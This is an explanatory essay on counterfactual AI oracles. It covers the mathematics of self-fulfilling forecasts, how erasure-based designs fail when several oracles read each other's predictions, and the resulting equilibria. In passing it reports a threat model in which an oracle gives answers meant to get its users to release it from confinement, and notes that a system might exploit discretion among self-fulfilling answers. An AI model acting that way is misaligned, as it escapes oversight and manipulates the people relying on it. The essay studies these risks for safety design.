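# Fixed points among several counterfactual oracles: how predictors that forecast one another reach an equilibrium or fail to

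## Predictions that change what they predict

In AI safety research, an oracle is a system that only answers questions and takes no other action. Some researchers see oracles as a safer way to use a very capable AI, but people act on the answers, so an answer can still change events. A counterfactual oracle is meant to exclude this influence from its calculations by predicting what would happen if its own answer had no effect, for instance because nobody read it. This works for a single oracle, but when several forecast the same thing, each one's prediction still assumes that people will read the others' answers. Together they can settle on a forecast that comes true only because it was announced. The tools for analysing this come largely from an older debate in economics about public forecasts.

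In an essay on how oracles generalise from their training, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein give the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts that prices will rise and sell if it predicts a fall. Their trades move prices in the predicted direction, so either forecast would look accurate afterwards.

### Response function, baseline and fixed point

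Suppose the question is whether a certain share will stand higher at the end of the month, and the forecast is a probability p between 0 and 1. Traders act on the forecast, so the true probability of a rise depends on p. The response function f is the rule that gives this true probability, f(p), once traders have read p. The baseline b is the true probability when nobody reads any prediction. In an invented case, let b be 0.6 and let

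f(p) = 0.6 + 0.6(p − 0.5).

A forecast of 0.5 provides no new information here and leaves the probability at its baseline. Each additional ten percentage points in the forecast raises the true probability by six points, because a confident forecast attracts buyers.

An analyst who privately estimates the probability at 0.6 is right as long as she doesn't publish her estimate. If she publishes 0.6, the probability rises to 0.66, so her estimate is too low. If she published 0.66 instead, the probability would be 0.696, so that estimate would also be too low. If she published 0.75, she would be right, because f(0.75) = 0.75. A prediction that is still correct after people have read it, so that f(p) = p, is called a fixed point. Here the fixed point is fifteen percentage points above the baseline, and the whole difference is due to the announcement.

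A response can also run against the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of machine-learning research on predictions that alter their own data, mention traffic forecasts: if a service predicts a quiet road, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) contains two simple formulas that cover much of this ground. One describes drift towards the forecast, as with inflation, where expecting higher prices helps to bring them about:

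f(p) = αp + (1 − α)b,

with α between 0 and 1 measuring how strongly the forecast pulls. Setting f(p) = p gives p = b whenever α is below 1. So a forecast can have a large influence and still leave the baseline as the only self-consistent answer.

The other formula describes reversion towards one half. A forecast that one candidate is almost certain to win may keep that candidate's voters at home, and the race tightens. With ψ(p) = 4(p − 0.5)² as a measure of how extreme the forecast is,

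f(p) = 0.5ψ(p) + b(1 − ψ(p)).

If a candidate's baseline chance of winning is 0.8, publishing that forecast causes complacency, which lowers the chance to about 0.69. The fixed point is about 0.73, where the published forecast equals the chance of winning after the complacency it causes.

### Why a continuous response has a fixed point

A self-consistent forecast exists in all these examples, and one must exist whenever the response function f is continuous. On a graph of f, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal. The difference f(p) − p equals f(0) at p = 0, which cannot be negative because f(0) is a probability. At p = 1 it equals f(1) − 1, which cannot be positive because f(1) is also a probability. If f is continuous, so is the difference, and by the intermediate value theorem it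 must equal zero somewhere from p = 0 to p = 1, which means f(p) = p at that point.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the same argument, which they credit to the economist Herbert Simon, using a pencil line. If the line runs from any point on the left edge of the square to any point on the right edge, without leaving the square or lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal, however it rises and falls. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed point theorem replaces the intermediate value theorem.

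Simon was arguing against Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory. In his 1928 habilitation thesis, Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible in principle. He held that a forecast published with enough authority would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. He thought this difficulty applied to the social world in general and distinguished it from the natural world.

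In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani answered him with a model of a commodity market. Simon answered him the same year with a model of elections in which polls produce bandwagon and underdog effects. Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which nobody outside hears and so cannot affect events, from public ones. They asked when a public prediction could change the course of events and still come true. In their market, the price depends on what suppliers expect, and suppliers' expectations depend on the published forecast, so the price is a function of the forecast. If that function is continuous and bounded, a correct public forecast exists. They concluded that the serious difficulties in predicting social events are those of private prediction.

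That refutes the claim that publication *necessarily* falsifies a forecast, but it doesn't provide a method of forecasting. Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that the 1954 papers prove a suitable prediction exists without showing how to find one efficiently. Palacio-Vera (2023) raises a related objection in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. The forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and every degree of belief yields a different fixed point. In the share example, if traders respond half as strongly, so that f(p) = 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.5), the fixed point moves from 0.75 to about 0.64. An analyst who misjudges her own reputation will therefore publish the wrong number even if she knows everything about the company.

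The existence result also has limits. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question to a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. The sociologist Richard Henshel, cited in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), doubted the continuity assumption. He thought continuous reactions were so unlike real social behaviour that the theorem would rarely apply.

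### No fixed point, or too many

A correct forecast may not exist if the true probability does not vary continuously with the announced one. Suppose somebody has complete control over an event and wants to prove the forecaster wrong. He makes the event happen if the announced probability p is below one half, and prevents it otherwise. The true probability is then f(p) = 1 for p < 0.5 and f(p) = 0 for p ≥ 0.5. No announcement is correct, because the graph of f jumps over the diagonal y = p at p = 0.5 without touching it.

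A small amount of smoothing restores the fixed point. If the true probability falls in a straight line from 1 at p = 0.45 to 0 at p = 0.55, it equals the forecast at p = 0.5. This kind of smoothing is more likely in large populations, where people react at slightly different thresholds and the total changes gradually, than when one person or one rule decides the outcome.

Another solution is to randomise the forecast. Perdomo shows in general that a forecaster who does this can satisfy demanding tests of calibration (agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) even when the response is discontinuous. Against the contrarian, tossing a coin to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.51 gives an average forecast of 0.5, and the event happens half the time. But it happens every time after 0.49 and never after 0.51, so each forecast is off by about a half. Perdomo warns that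 predictions can pass such tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

More often the trouble is an excess of fixed points. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and how hard everyone works and how much money comes in will depend on it. Heitzig's response function is

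f(p) = p − (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(25p/12 + 25/36).

The term after the minus sign is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so each of these is a fixed point, though 0.8 is unstable. The baseline, which is the founder's chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, is 0.4. An oracle instructed to give an answer that stays true once she has read it could tell her that she will probably fail or that she will probably succeed, and it would be right either way.

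Accuracy alone cannot determine which of these predictions the oracle should give. Hudson and Treutlein note that one would like it to choose the prediction that is better for humanity, but choosing well among futures requires good values, and avoiding that requirement was a large part of the reason for building an oracle. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use whatever discretion the selection rule leaves it.

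### Armstrong's counterfactual oracle

Stuart Armstrong proposes asking the oracle a different question, one whose correct answer does not depend on the oracle's reply. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead its users to release it from confinement. If release brings the highest reward, the oracle will give that answer. To prevent this, they propose never rewarding the oracle for an answer that somebody reads.

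After the oracle gives its answer, an erasure occurs with some small probability ε. In an erasure, nobody sees the answer until the outcome is known, and an automatic system stores the answer and scores it against what happened. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and its episode ends before anyone reads the answer. The oracle does not know in advance which case it is in, but it can earn a score only when there is an erasure, so it does best by answering as if one will occur.

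The score has to be a proper scoring rule, one on which honest probabilities earn the highest expected score. The negative squared error is an example. For a yes-or-no event, write y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if not, and let the score be −(y − p)². On erased occasions nobody reads any prediction, so the event has probability b whatever p the oracle gave. Its expected reward over all occasions is therefore

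−ε[(p − b)² + b(1 − b)].

The term b(1 − b) is the uncertainty in the event itself, which the oracle cannot change. The other term is smallest when p = b. The factor ε shrinks the reward without changing the best answer, so rare erasures are enough in principle. For a general quantity F and erasure event E, Armstrong and O'Rourke write the best answer as the conditional expectation E(F|E). Their argument depends on this expectation being the same, given an erasure, for every answer the oracle might give.

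So the best answer is b, a single number that the oracle reaches without solving f(p) = p. The shape of f doesn't matter, so the design works equally well for the contrarian, who leaves no fixed point, and the startup, which has three. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the same idea as a causal graph with two copies of the world, an actual one in which people read the answer and a counterfactual one in which nobody does. The reward depends only on the counterfactual copy, and no arrow leads from the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

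The table compares the oracle's answer with what happens after people read it. The contrarian is assumed here to toss a fair coin if he hears no forecast.

| Case | Fixed points | Counterfactual oracle's answer, b | True probability once people read b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Election with complacent voters | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Contrarian | none | 0.50 | 0 |
| Startup | 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

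The gaps in the last column are the basis of an objection by Heitzig. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this answer" is false, so if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the oracle has described the wrong world. The objection is correct, and better training would not help, because even a perfect counterfactual oracle produces these gaps. Armstrong and O'Rourke found such a gap when they trained a small network on the profits of fictional companies. How much the gap matters depends on the question. For the share price the error is six points, which many users would accept in return for an oracle that gains nothing by moving the market. Against the contrarian the answer is useless as a forecast, although any other single number would miss by at least a half.

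There are also practical drawbacks. When nobody has seen the answer, the event must still resolve, and the automatic system must be able to measure it. For example, Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Hudson and Treutlein add that training is slow and expensive, because the oracle learns only from the small share of its answers that stay hidden.

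### The assumption behind the baseline

The derivation also assumed that the event's probability on erased occasions is b, its probability when nobody reads *any* prediction. An erasure hides only the oracle's own prediction, but the two probabilities are equal if nobody reads another prediction of the same thing when this one is erased.

To avoid this danger, Armstrong and O'Rourke give the rule that users should not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If the first oracle expects them to do so, its best answer becomes E(F|E₁), the expected outcome given that its own answer is hidden. The users wanted E(F|E₁, E₂), the expected outcome given that both answers are hidden. These can differ because, when the first answer is hidden, people may still read the second and act on it.

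The rule is hard to keep. Hudson and Treutlein expect operators to want an answer to every question and to ask again, perhaps in different words, when an answer is erased. One operator also can't keep the rule on behalf of another. If two companies each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices, an erasure at one company doesn't stop the market from reading the other's forecast.

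## Setting up a system of oracles and solving for its equilibria

In Hudson and Treutlein's example, OpenAI and DeepMind have each built a counterfactual oracle, and both companies ask about semiconductor prices. OpenAI's oracle predicts prices as if nobody will see its own forecast, but it accounts for people seeing the forecast from DeepMind's oracle. DeepMind's oracle does the same with OpenAI's forecast. So both oracles predict prices in a market where buyers have read a forecast, although both companies wanted to know about a market where nobody has.

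### Two companies, two equations

Suppose the question is whether chip prices will rise by more than ten per cent next quarter. Let p₁ be the forecast of OpenAI's oracle and p₂ the forecast of DeepMind's. OpenAI's oracle earns a score only when an erasure hides p₁. Buyers then see only p₂, so the event has probability f(p₂) instead of b. The oracle's best response to p₂, the forecast with the highest expected score, is therefore p₁ = f(p₂). By the same reasoning, the best response of DeepMind's oracle to p₁ is p₂ = f(p₁). A pair of forecasts that satisfies both equations is an equilibrium.

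In an invented market, buyers without a forecast order extra stock as a precaution, and the probability of a price rise is b = 0.8. Buyers with a forecast order according to it, which gives

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.

Any forecast calms this market, since f(p) is never above 0.7, and a low forecast calms it most. A single counterfactual oracle would answer 0.80. With two oracles, substituting one equation into the other gives p₁ = 0.3 + 0.25p₁, so p₁ = p₂ = 0.4. Adding the second oracle halves the forecast, even though the supply of chips hasn't changed. The new answer is a fixed point because f(0.4) = 0.4.

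Hudson and Treutlein reason through how two oracles would respond to each other, rather than solving equations. If one oracle were about to give a forecast that is not a fixed point, the other would predict the world that forecast would bring about. The exchange would continue until it reached a fixed point or the oracles ran out of computing power.

Either way, each oracle must correctly predict the other's forecast. This is a strong requirement, because OpenAI's oracle has to model its competitor as well as the chip market. If it is unsure about p₂, its best response is the average of f(p₂) over the forecasts it considers possible. If f is a straight line, this average equals f applied to the average forecast, so the uncertainty makes no difference. If f is curved, the uncertainty matters, and the two oracles may settle somewhere other than a fixed point.

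### The leak probability

The two equations also assume that the other company's forecast is certain to reach the public. Often this is only likely. Let the leak probability r be the chance that, in the world an oracle is predicting, people read some other oracle's prediction of the same thing. If they read another forecast q, the event has probability f(q), and if they read nothing it has probability b. The best answer is therefore (1 − r)b + r f(q). Oracles with the same design and the same information will give the same answer, so q = p and

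p = (1 − r)b + r f(p).

This equation is a simplification introduced here and does not appear in Hudson and Treutlein or in Armstrong and O'Rourke. It is one way to spell out the quantity E(F|E₁) from Armstrong and O'Rourke's warning about asking a second oracle. An oracle whose own answer is hidden averages over the cases where the other answer is also hidden and the cases where it is visible, and r is the weight on the cases where it is visible.

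Among other things, the equation leaves out any connection between the leak and the event itself. If companies mostly release forecasts when prices are already about to jump, neither b nor f describes the market correctly. The equation also assumes that readers trust every oracle equally and that the chance of a leak doesn't depend on the forecast. A company that publishes only alarming forecasts would break the second assumption.

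For a straight-line response f(p) = c + sp, the solution is

p = [(1 − r)b + rc] / (1 − rs),

provided rs is not 1. The table applies this to the chip market, where c = 0.2, s = 0.5 and b = 0.8.

| Leak probability r | Equilibrium forecast p | True probability f(p) after people read p | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

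As r rises, the forecast moves away from the baseline and its error after publication shrinks. Rearranging the equation shows why:

p − f(p) = (1 − r)(b − f(p)).

The error is a fraction 1 − r of the gap between the baseline and the true probability after publication. An operator who checks published forecasts against outcomes would therefore see the leak as an improvement. But the operator would lose the protection the erasures were supposed to provide, because at r = 1 the oracles are back at the fixed points of f.

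The two companies' leak probability follows from how they schedule their erasures. If each hides a forecast at random with probability ε, independently of the other, then r = 1 − ε. Erasures are meant to be rare, so r is close to 1. (If the companies always erased together, r would be 0.)

The same equation works for quantities. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a network on fictional companies whose profit, once the prediction was published, was 70 per cent of their baseline profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. A company with a baseline profit of 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. Their experiment had only one oracle. With two oracles and r = 1, the equation becomes p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p, and both would predict 10.5, which is 75 per cent above the baseline. Every company in the experiment would show the same proportional increase. At r = 0.5, the two oracles would predict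 about 7.3, about 21 per cent above the baseline.

### Several fixed points

With more than one fixed point, the leak probability can determine how many equilibria exist as well as where they lie. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction when they decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run is

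f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose two newspapers each have a counterfactual oracle, and the chance of a run without any prediction is 0.2 (an invented number, since the paper gives no baseline). At r = 1, both newspapers could predict 0.9, and each prediction would be a best response to the other. Neither prediction would be chosen to cause a run, and each would be correct about what happens when it stays hidden.

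If each newspaper independently hides one prediction in a hundred, the leak probability r is 0.99 and three equilibria remain, at about 0.10, 0.62 and 0.88. If each hides one in twenty, r is 0.95 and only one remains, at about 0.11. The upper two disappear when r falls below roughly 0.96. For p between 0.6 and 0.9, the response f(p) exceeds p by at most about two percentage points, so a slight pull towards the baseline is enough to remove them. If depositors panicked more strongly, the upper equilibria would persist at much lower leak probabilities.

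Oesterheld and colleagues note that f has a unique fixed point if its Lipschitz constant is below 1, which means that the true probability always changes by less than the forecast does. The leak-probability equation multiplies the response by r, so only one common answer is possible if r times that constant is below 1. In the bank example, f rises by at most about 1.25 points for each point in the forecast, so any leak probability below 0.8 leaves a single answer, whatever the baseline. There can also be a single answer at higher leak probabilities. With a baseline of 0.2, the upper equilibria disappear while the leak probability is still well above 0.8.

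### Repeated questions

One company with one oracle can produce the same problem by asking again. Suppose that an erasure hides each answer with probability ε, and that after an erasure the operators repeat the question with probability a. Their new answer may be erased too, in which case they face the same choice. Given that one answer is hidden, the chance that they eventually read another is

r = a(1 − ε) + aεr, so r = a(1 − ε) / (1 − aε).

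If the operators give up half the time and erasures are rare, r is about one half. If they never give up, a = 1 and therefore r = 1, and raising the erasure rate doesn't help because they just ask more often. In the chip market, their oracle would answer 0.40, the same as the two companies' oracles.

This calculation assumes that the oracle gives the same answer each time, for example because it can't tell how many times the operators have already asked. If the oracle knew that they would never ask more than twice, its second answer would be the baseline, 0.80, because another erasure would leave them with nothing to read. Its first answer would then be close to f(0.80) = 0.60. A chain that stops after a known number of steps can therefore end far from a fixed point.

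Repetition is also hard to recognise. Hudson and Treutlein point out that an oracle's answers to different questions can be logically connected, so one answer can reveal information about a hidden prediction. Suppose an erasure hides the chip forecast, but the operators read the same oracle's forecast of a phone maker's costs. They can work out much of what the hidden forecast said. The outcome the automatic system records for the chip question then reflects that information, and training moves the oracle towards a fixed point. The equation only approximates this case because readers learn only part of the forecast.

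### A lone oracle that expects a successor

Besides using erasure, we can try to exclude an oracle's influence by having it predict a world in which it doesn't exist. Hudson and Treutlein show that this can fail even when only one oracle exists. When an oracle is asked an important question, that is strong evidence that people want an oracle's answer to it. If this oracle didn't exist, they would have a reason to build another. That successor would also be a counterfactual oracle, predicting a world without itself. The original oracle's prediction then depends on the successor's, which depends on a further successor's.

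Here r is the chance that people would build a replacement and read its answer early enough to affect the outcome. For a question about next week's chip prices, this chance is probably negligible, and the oracle's answer stays near the baseline. For a question about the industry in twenty years, it could be close to 1. So this design gives the least protection on long-range questions, for which people might most want a powerful oracle. If r = 1, no member of the imagined series predicts a world without a forecast, so b does not constrain the series, and any fixed point of f satisfies the equation.

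The exact counterfactual matters. A world in which nobody *can* build an oracle has r = 0 by definition, but Hudson and Treutlein say it would differ so much from the actual world that predictions about it would be less useful for some purposes. They also know of no way to train for it, because no real question resolves in such a world.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the planning world, an internal model the system uses to choose its answer. As a result, real operators never have to go without an answer. The leak probability depends on what the planning world contains. If it includes other companies' oracles and their readers, the two-company equations apply again.

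### When the oracles disagree

Hudson and Treutlein state that the only equilibria are fixed points. When both oracles give the same answer this is immediate, because p₁ = f(p₂) with p₁ = p₂ = p is just p = f(p). But the two equations don't require equal answers. Suppose people work against whatever they read, so that

f(p) = 1 − p.

The only fixed point of f(p) = 1 − p is 0.5, but the forecasts 0.2 and 0.8 also form an equilibrium. The event has probability 0.2 if people read only the 0.8 forecast and 0.8 if they read only the 0.2 forecast, so each forecast is the best response to the other. Such a pair is called a two-cycle, and for this f, any two different forecasts that add up to 1 form one.

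Each oracle in the pair looks accurate in its own training data. When an erasure hides the forecast of 0.2, people see only the other oracle's forecast of 0.8, and the event happens 20% of the time. But on ordinary days they see both forecasts. If they respond to the average, the event happens half the time, and both oracles are wrong by 30 percentage points. This error doesn't show up in either oracle's scores, because they aren't scored on ordinary days.

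A short calculation shows when two-cycles can occur. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

p₁ − p₂ = f(p₂) − f(p₁).

If the forecasts differ, the line through the two corresponding points on the graph of f must have a slope of −1. An f that never falls has no such pair of points, so Hudson and Treutlein's claim is correct for every purely self-fulfilling response, including rising share prices. It is also correct when the response moves against a change in the forecast, but by a smaller amount. The bank-run example has no two-cycles either, because its f never falls steeply enough.

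The exceptions therefore come from strongly self-defeating forecasts. These matter for safety because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes, someone who asks an oracle to identify future risks *wants* predictions that defeat themselves. Suppose two governments' oracles forecast a cyberattack, and a high forecast makes everyone install protection. One oracle could call the attack likely while the other calls it unlikely, and each would be correct about what would happen if people read only the other's forecast. Someone comparing the two might conclude that one oracle was faulty.

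The disagreement under f(p) = 1 − p exists only when the leak probability r is exactly 1. If r is lower, disagreement requires a slope of −1/r, which is steeper than this f's slope of −1. A steeper response can sustain disagreement when r is below 1. For example, the smoothed contrarian's response falls from 1 to 0 between p = 0.45 and p = 0.55. With r = 0.99 and a baseline of 0.5, the forecasts 0.005 and 0.995 are best responses to each other.

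### Adding a third oracle

To extend the equations to more oracles, one has to decide how people combine several forecasts. A natural choice is the average. With three oracles and f(p) = 1 − p, an oracle whose forecast is hidden expects people to read the average of the other two, so

p₁ = 1 − (p₂ + p₃)/2,

and similarly for p₂ and p₃. Writing T for the sum of all three forecasts turns this into p₁ = 2 − T. The equations for p₂ and p₃ also reduce to 2 − T, so the three forecasts must be equal, and each is 0.5. The third oracle has removed the whole family of two-cycles.

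It removes them because each oracle now has less influence on what the others respond to. With n oracles, the averages that two of them face differ by 1/(n − 1) of the difference between their forecasts. For those two to disagree, the line through the corresponding points on the graph of f must have a slope of −(n − 1), which is −2 for three oracles and −10 for eleven. So as the number of oracles grows, Hudson and Treutlein's claim holds for more response functions.

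Oracles can still disagree in equilibrium if people respond sharply enough to the forecasts. With the smoothed contrarian, for example, three oracles can forecast 1, 0 and 0.5. For the oracle that answers 1, the other two forecasts average 0.25, so the contrarian makes the event happen. For the oracle that answers 0, the others average 0.75, so he prevents it. For the third, the others average 0.5, which makes the true probability 0.5. The result also depends on people averaging the forecasts. If they responded only to the most pessimistic one, a single oracle could keep its full influence however many oracles there were.

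### The oracle game

In the terms of game theory, the oracles' best responses define a Nash equilibrium: a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own. The players are the oracles, the choices are their forecasts, and each oracle's payoff is its expected score on the occasions when an erasure hides its answer. In a companion essay, Treutlein and Hudson apply the same idea to the inside of a single oracle. Their "oracle game" has two players. One is a forecaster, who chooses a prediction p. The other is a world model, which chooses a probability q for the event. Writing S(p, q) for the expected score of forecast p when the event has probability q, the payoffs are

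U₁ = S(p, q) for the forecaster, and U₂ = −½(f(p) − q)² for the world model.

The forecaster is rewarded for matching the world model's probability, and the world model is rewarded for correctly predicting what happens after people read the forecast. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, where an honest report is the only one that maximizes the expected score, the forecaster's best choice is p = q and the world model's is q = f(p). Both conditions can hold only when p = f(p), so the Nash equilibria of the game correspond exactly to the fixed points of f.

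Treutlein and Hudson connect this with performative stability, a concept from performative prediction in machine learning. A prediction p* is performatively stable if it is optimal for the outcomes it brings about, with those outcomes held fixed. In symbols, p* is the value of p that maximises S(p, f(p*)). The probability f(p*) stays fixed as p varies, so the predictor isn't rewarded for making the world easier to predict.

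A prediction is stable exactly when it is a fixed point. If p* is a fixed point, then S(p*, f(p*)) = S(p*, p*), and because the scoring rule is proper, no other p scores higher when the event has probability p*. So p* is stable. Conversely, if p* is stable, it maximises the score when the event has probability f(p*). Only the forecast f(p*) does that, so p* = f(p*).

The result matters in practice because the two players could be parts of one trained system. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that training on historical data might produce such a system, since predictions can't change past data and training therefore doesn't reward an oracle for learning to influence events. The oracle might learn to model the world accurately and report what the model implies. When people later act on its answers, these two behaviours would be enough to lead it to fixed points. By contrast, maximising S(p, f(p)),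 which includes the prediction's influence, generally doesn't produce a fixed point.

But the oracle game does not establish Hudson and Treutlein's claim about two companies. It has one forecast and one belief about the world, which must be equal in equilibrium. With f(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 0.2 and a belief of 0.8 are not an equilibrium, because the forecaster would do better to report 0.8. The two-company system has two forecasts, which need not be equal. A common forecast at r = 1 is performatively stable in the single-oracle sense, but a two-cycle is not.

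*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains two equilibrium concepts used in machine-learning work on several predictors that share an environment. In a "performatively stable equilibrium", each predictor is optimal for the data as they stand. In a "Nash equilibrium", each predictor is optimal even after accounting for how a change in its own model would alter the data. The two can differ for navigation apps, because each app's routes change the traffic it has to predict. They coincide for counterfactual oracles, because each oracle is scored in a world affected by the other oracles' forecasts but not by its own.

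### Responses that jump

If f is continuous, a common equilibrium forecast must exist, because the right-hand side of the leak-probability equation is then continuous too. For the unsmoothed contrarian, f jumps from 1 to 0 at one half and has no fixed point. Two oracles can still reach an equilibrium against him by answering 0 and 1, since f(1) = 0 and f(0) = 1.

If the oracles are copies that always give the same answer, that option is unavailable, and even a small leak prevents an exact solution. With b = 0.5 and r = 0.02, the right-hand side of the equation is 0.51 for every p below one half and 0.49 for every other p, so no p satisfies the equation. The failure hardly matters here because an answer of 0.5 is off by only one percentage point, but at r = 1 the same answer is off by fifty points.

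Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, restore an exact solution by letting answers be random. They use "oracle" in the sense of theoretical computer science, where it means a device that a program can consult. Theirs answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?", where M may itself consult the same device. A reflective oracle obeys three rules:

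- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability equals p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

The contrarian corresponds to a program that queries the device about whether the program's own probability of returning 1 is greater than one half. It returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so either definite answer would be wrong. If the device answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the one case in which the rules permit a random answer.

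On a graph of f, this fills the jump at p = 0.5 with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal at 0.5. The contrarian's response there can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the odds of the random answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove the general result with an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which applies when each input has a set of permitted outputs. Each set must be non-empty, closed and convex (containing everything between any two of its members). If a sequence of inputs and permitted outputs converges, the limiting output must also be permitted for the limiting input. Their theorem covers all such programs at once, including programs that ask about one another in a circle.

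The random answer has to remain unpredictable to the person who reacts to it. In the model, separate consultations are independent, even on the same question. A user could ask whether the contrarian's event has a probability above 0.49 and hear yes, ask about 0.51 and hear no, and correctly conclude that the probability is about one half. The contrarian acts on a separate answer. If he acted on the same random answer that the user heard, the user could infer his action from it, and one half would no longer be the best forecast.

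Fallenstein and colleagues also show that reflective oracles lead to Nash equilibria. Each player, choosing between actions 0 and 1, imagines a coin that is more likely to land on 1 than on 0 if and only if action 1 has the higher expected payoff. The player asks the oracle whether the coin's probability of landing on 1 is greater than one half, and acts on the answer. The conditions for a truthful answer are then the same as the conditions for a best response. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, each player chooses heads half the time.

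Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle produces it. Randomising therefore guarantees that an equilibrium exists but doesn't determine which one occurs. In a game with a good equilibrium and a bad one, both are compatible with truthful answers, and the three rules give no basis for choosing between them.

Machine learning has a similar remedy for predictors that retrain on the data they influence. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses an example with the same kind of jump at one half. A model that retrains only on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no single model is performatively stable. The paper proves that a random mixture of models can be stable without any continuity assumption, and extends the proof to several predictors whose data depend on one another's models.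 Stability then means that no predictor could have done better on average by using one fixed model on the same data, which is a weaker guarantee than a correct forecast on each occasion. In the example, the mixture concentrates close to one half while every outcome is 0 or 1, so each forecast is wrong by about a half.

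## The chain of n oracles, step by step

Hudson and Treutlein argue that the non-existence design, in which an oracle predicts a world without itself, also leads towards fixed points when several oracles use it. If n such oracles exist, each predicts a world that contains the other n − 1. Its answer depends on what those n − 1 oracles would forecast there, and each of them would in turn predict a world without itself.

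### From one oracle to n

Write A(n) for the forecast that each oracle gives when n identical oracles exist. A lone oracle predicts a world without forecasts, so A(1) = b. With two oracles, each predicts a world in which the other is alone. The other would answer b there, people would read that answer, and the event would have probability f(b), so A(2) = f(b). With three oracles, each predicts a world in which people read A(2), so A(3) = f(f(b)). In general,

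A(n) = f(A(n − 1)), with A(1) = b,

and the forecast is f applied n − 1 times to the baseline.

Hudson and Treutlein write that each oracle ends up "n iterations into the prediction process", which is one more than the n − 1 applications of f counted here. The two counts agree if the baseline prediction b is the first iteration, since the chain from b to A(n) contains n predictions with n − 1 applications of f between them. People then read A(n) and respond to it, which applies f once more. With n oracles, the true probability of the event is therefore f(A(n)), which equals A(n + 1), the forecast that n + 1 oracles would have made.

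Under the non-existence design, OpenAI's oracle is missing from the imagined world, and DeepMind's oracle there takes this into account. Each step removes one more oracle, until none is left and the event has its baseline probability. The erasure design has no such chain, because DeepMind's oracle still factors in people reading OpenAI's forecast, even though OpenAI's oracle computes that forecast as if it will be hidden.

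So the chain gives a single answer for each n, even where the erasure equations have several solutions. In the bank-run example, two erasure oracles could both predict 0.9, but two non-existence oracles would both predict f(0.2), which is about 0.16. No number of non-existence oracles would predict 0.9.

### Three worked chains

The table gives the forecasts for three examples, rounded to two decimal places. The chip market is the earlier one, with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p and b = 0.8. The startup is Heitzig's, with a baseline of 0.4. The cyberattack is an invented case in which forecasts strongly defeat themselves, with b = 0.6 and

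f(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p, cut off at 0.05 and 0.95.

| Number of oracles n | Chip market | Startup | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.95 |

The true probability after people have read the forecasts appears one row further down. With two oracles in the chip market, for example, both forecast 0.60 and the true probability is 0.50.

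### The chip market: steady approach to one fixed point

Each additional oracle halves the distance between the forecast and the fixed point at 0.40. For any straight-line response f(p) = c + sp with fixed point p* = c/(1 − s), the forecast is

A(n) = p* + sⁿ⁻¹(b − p*),

which here is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹. The share-price analyst's successive estimates, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.696, are likewise the forecasts that one, two and three oracles would give for that share.

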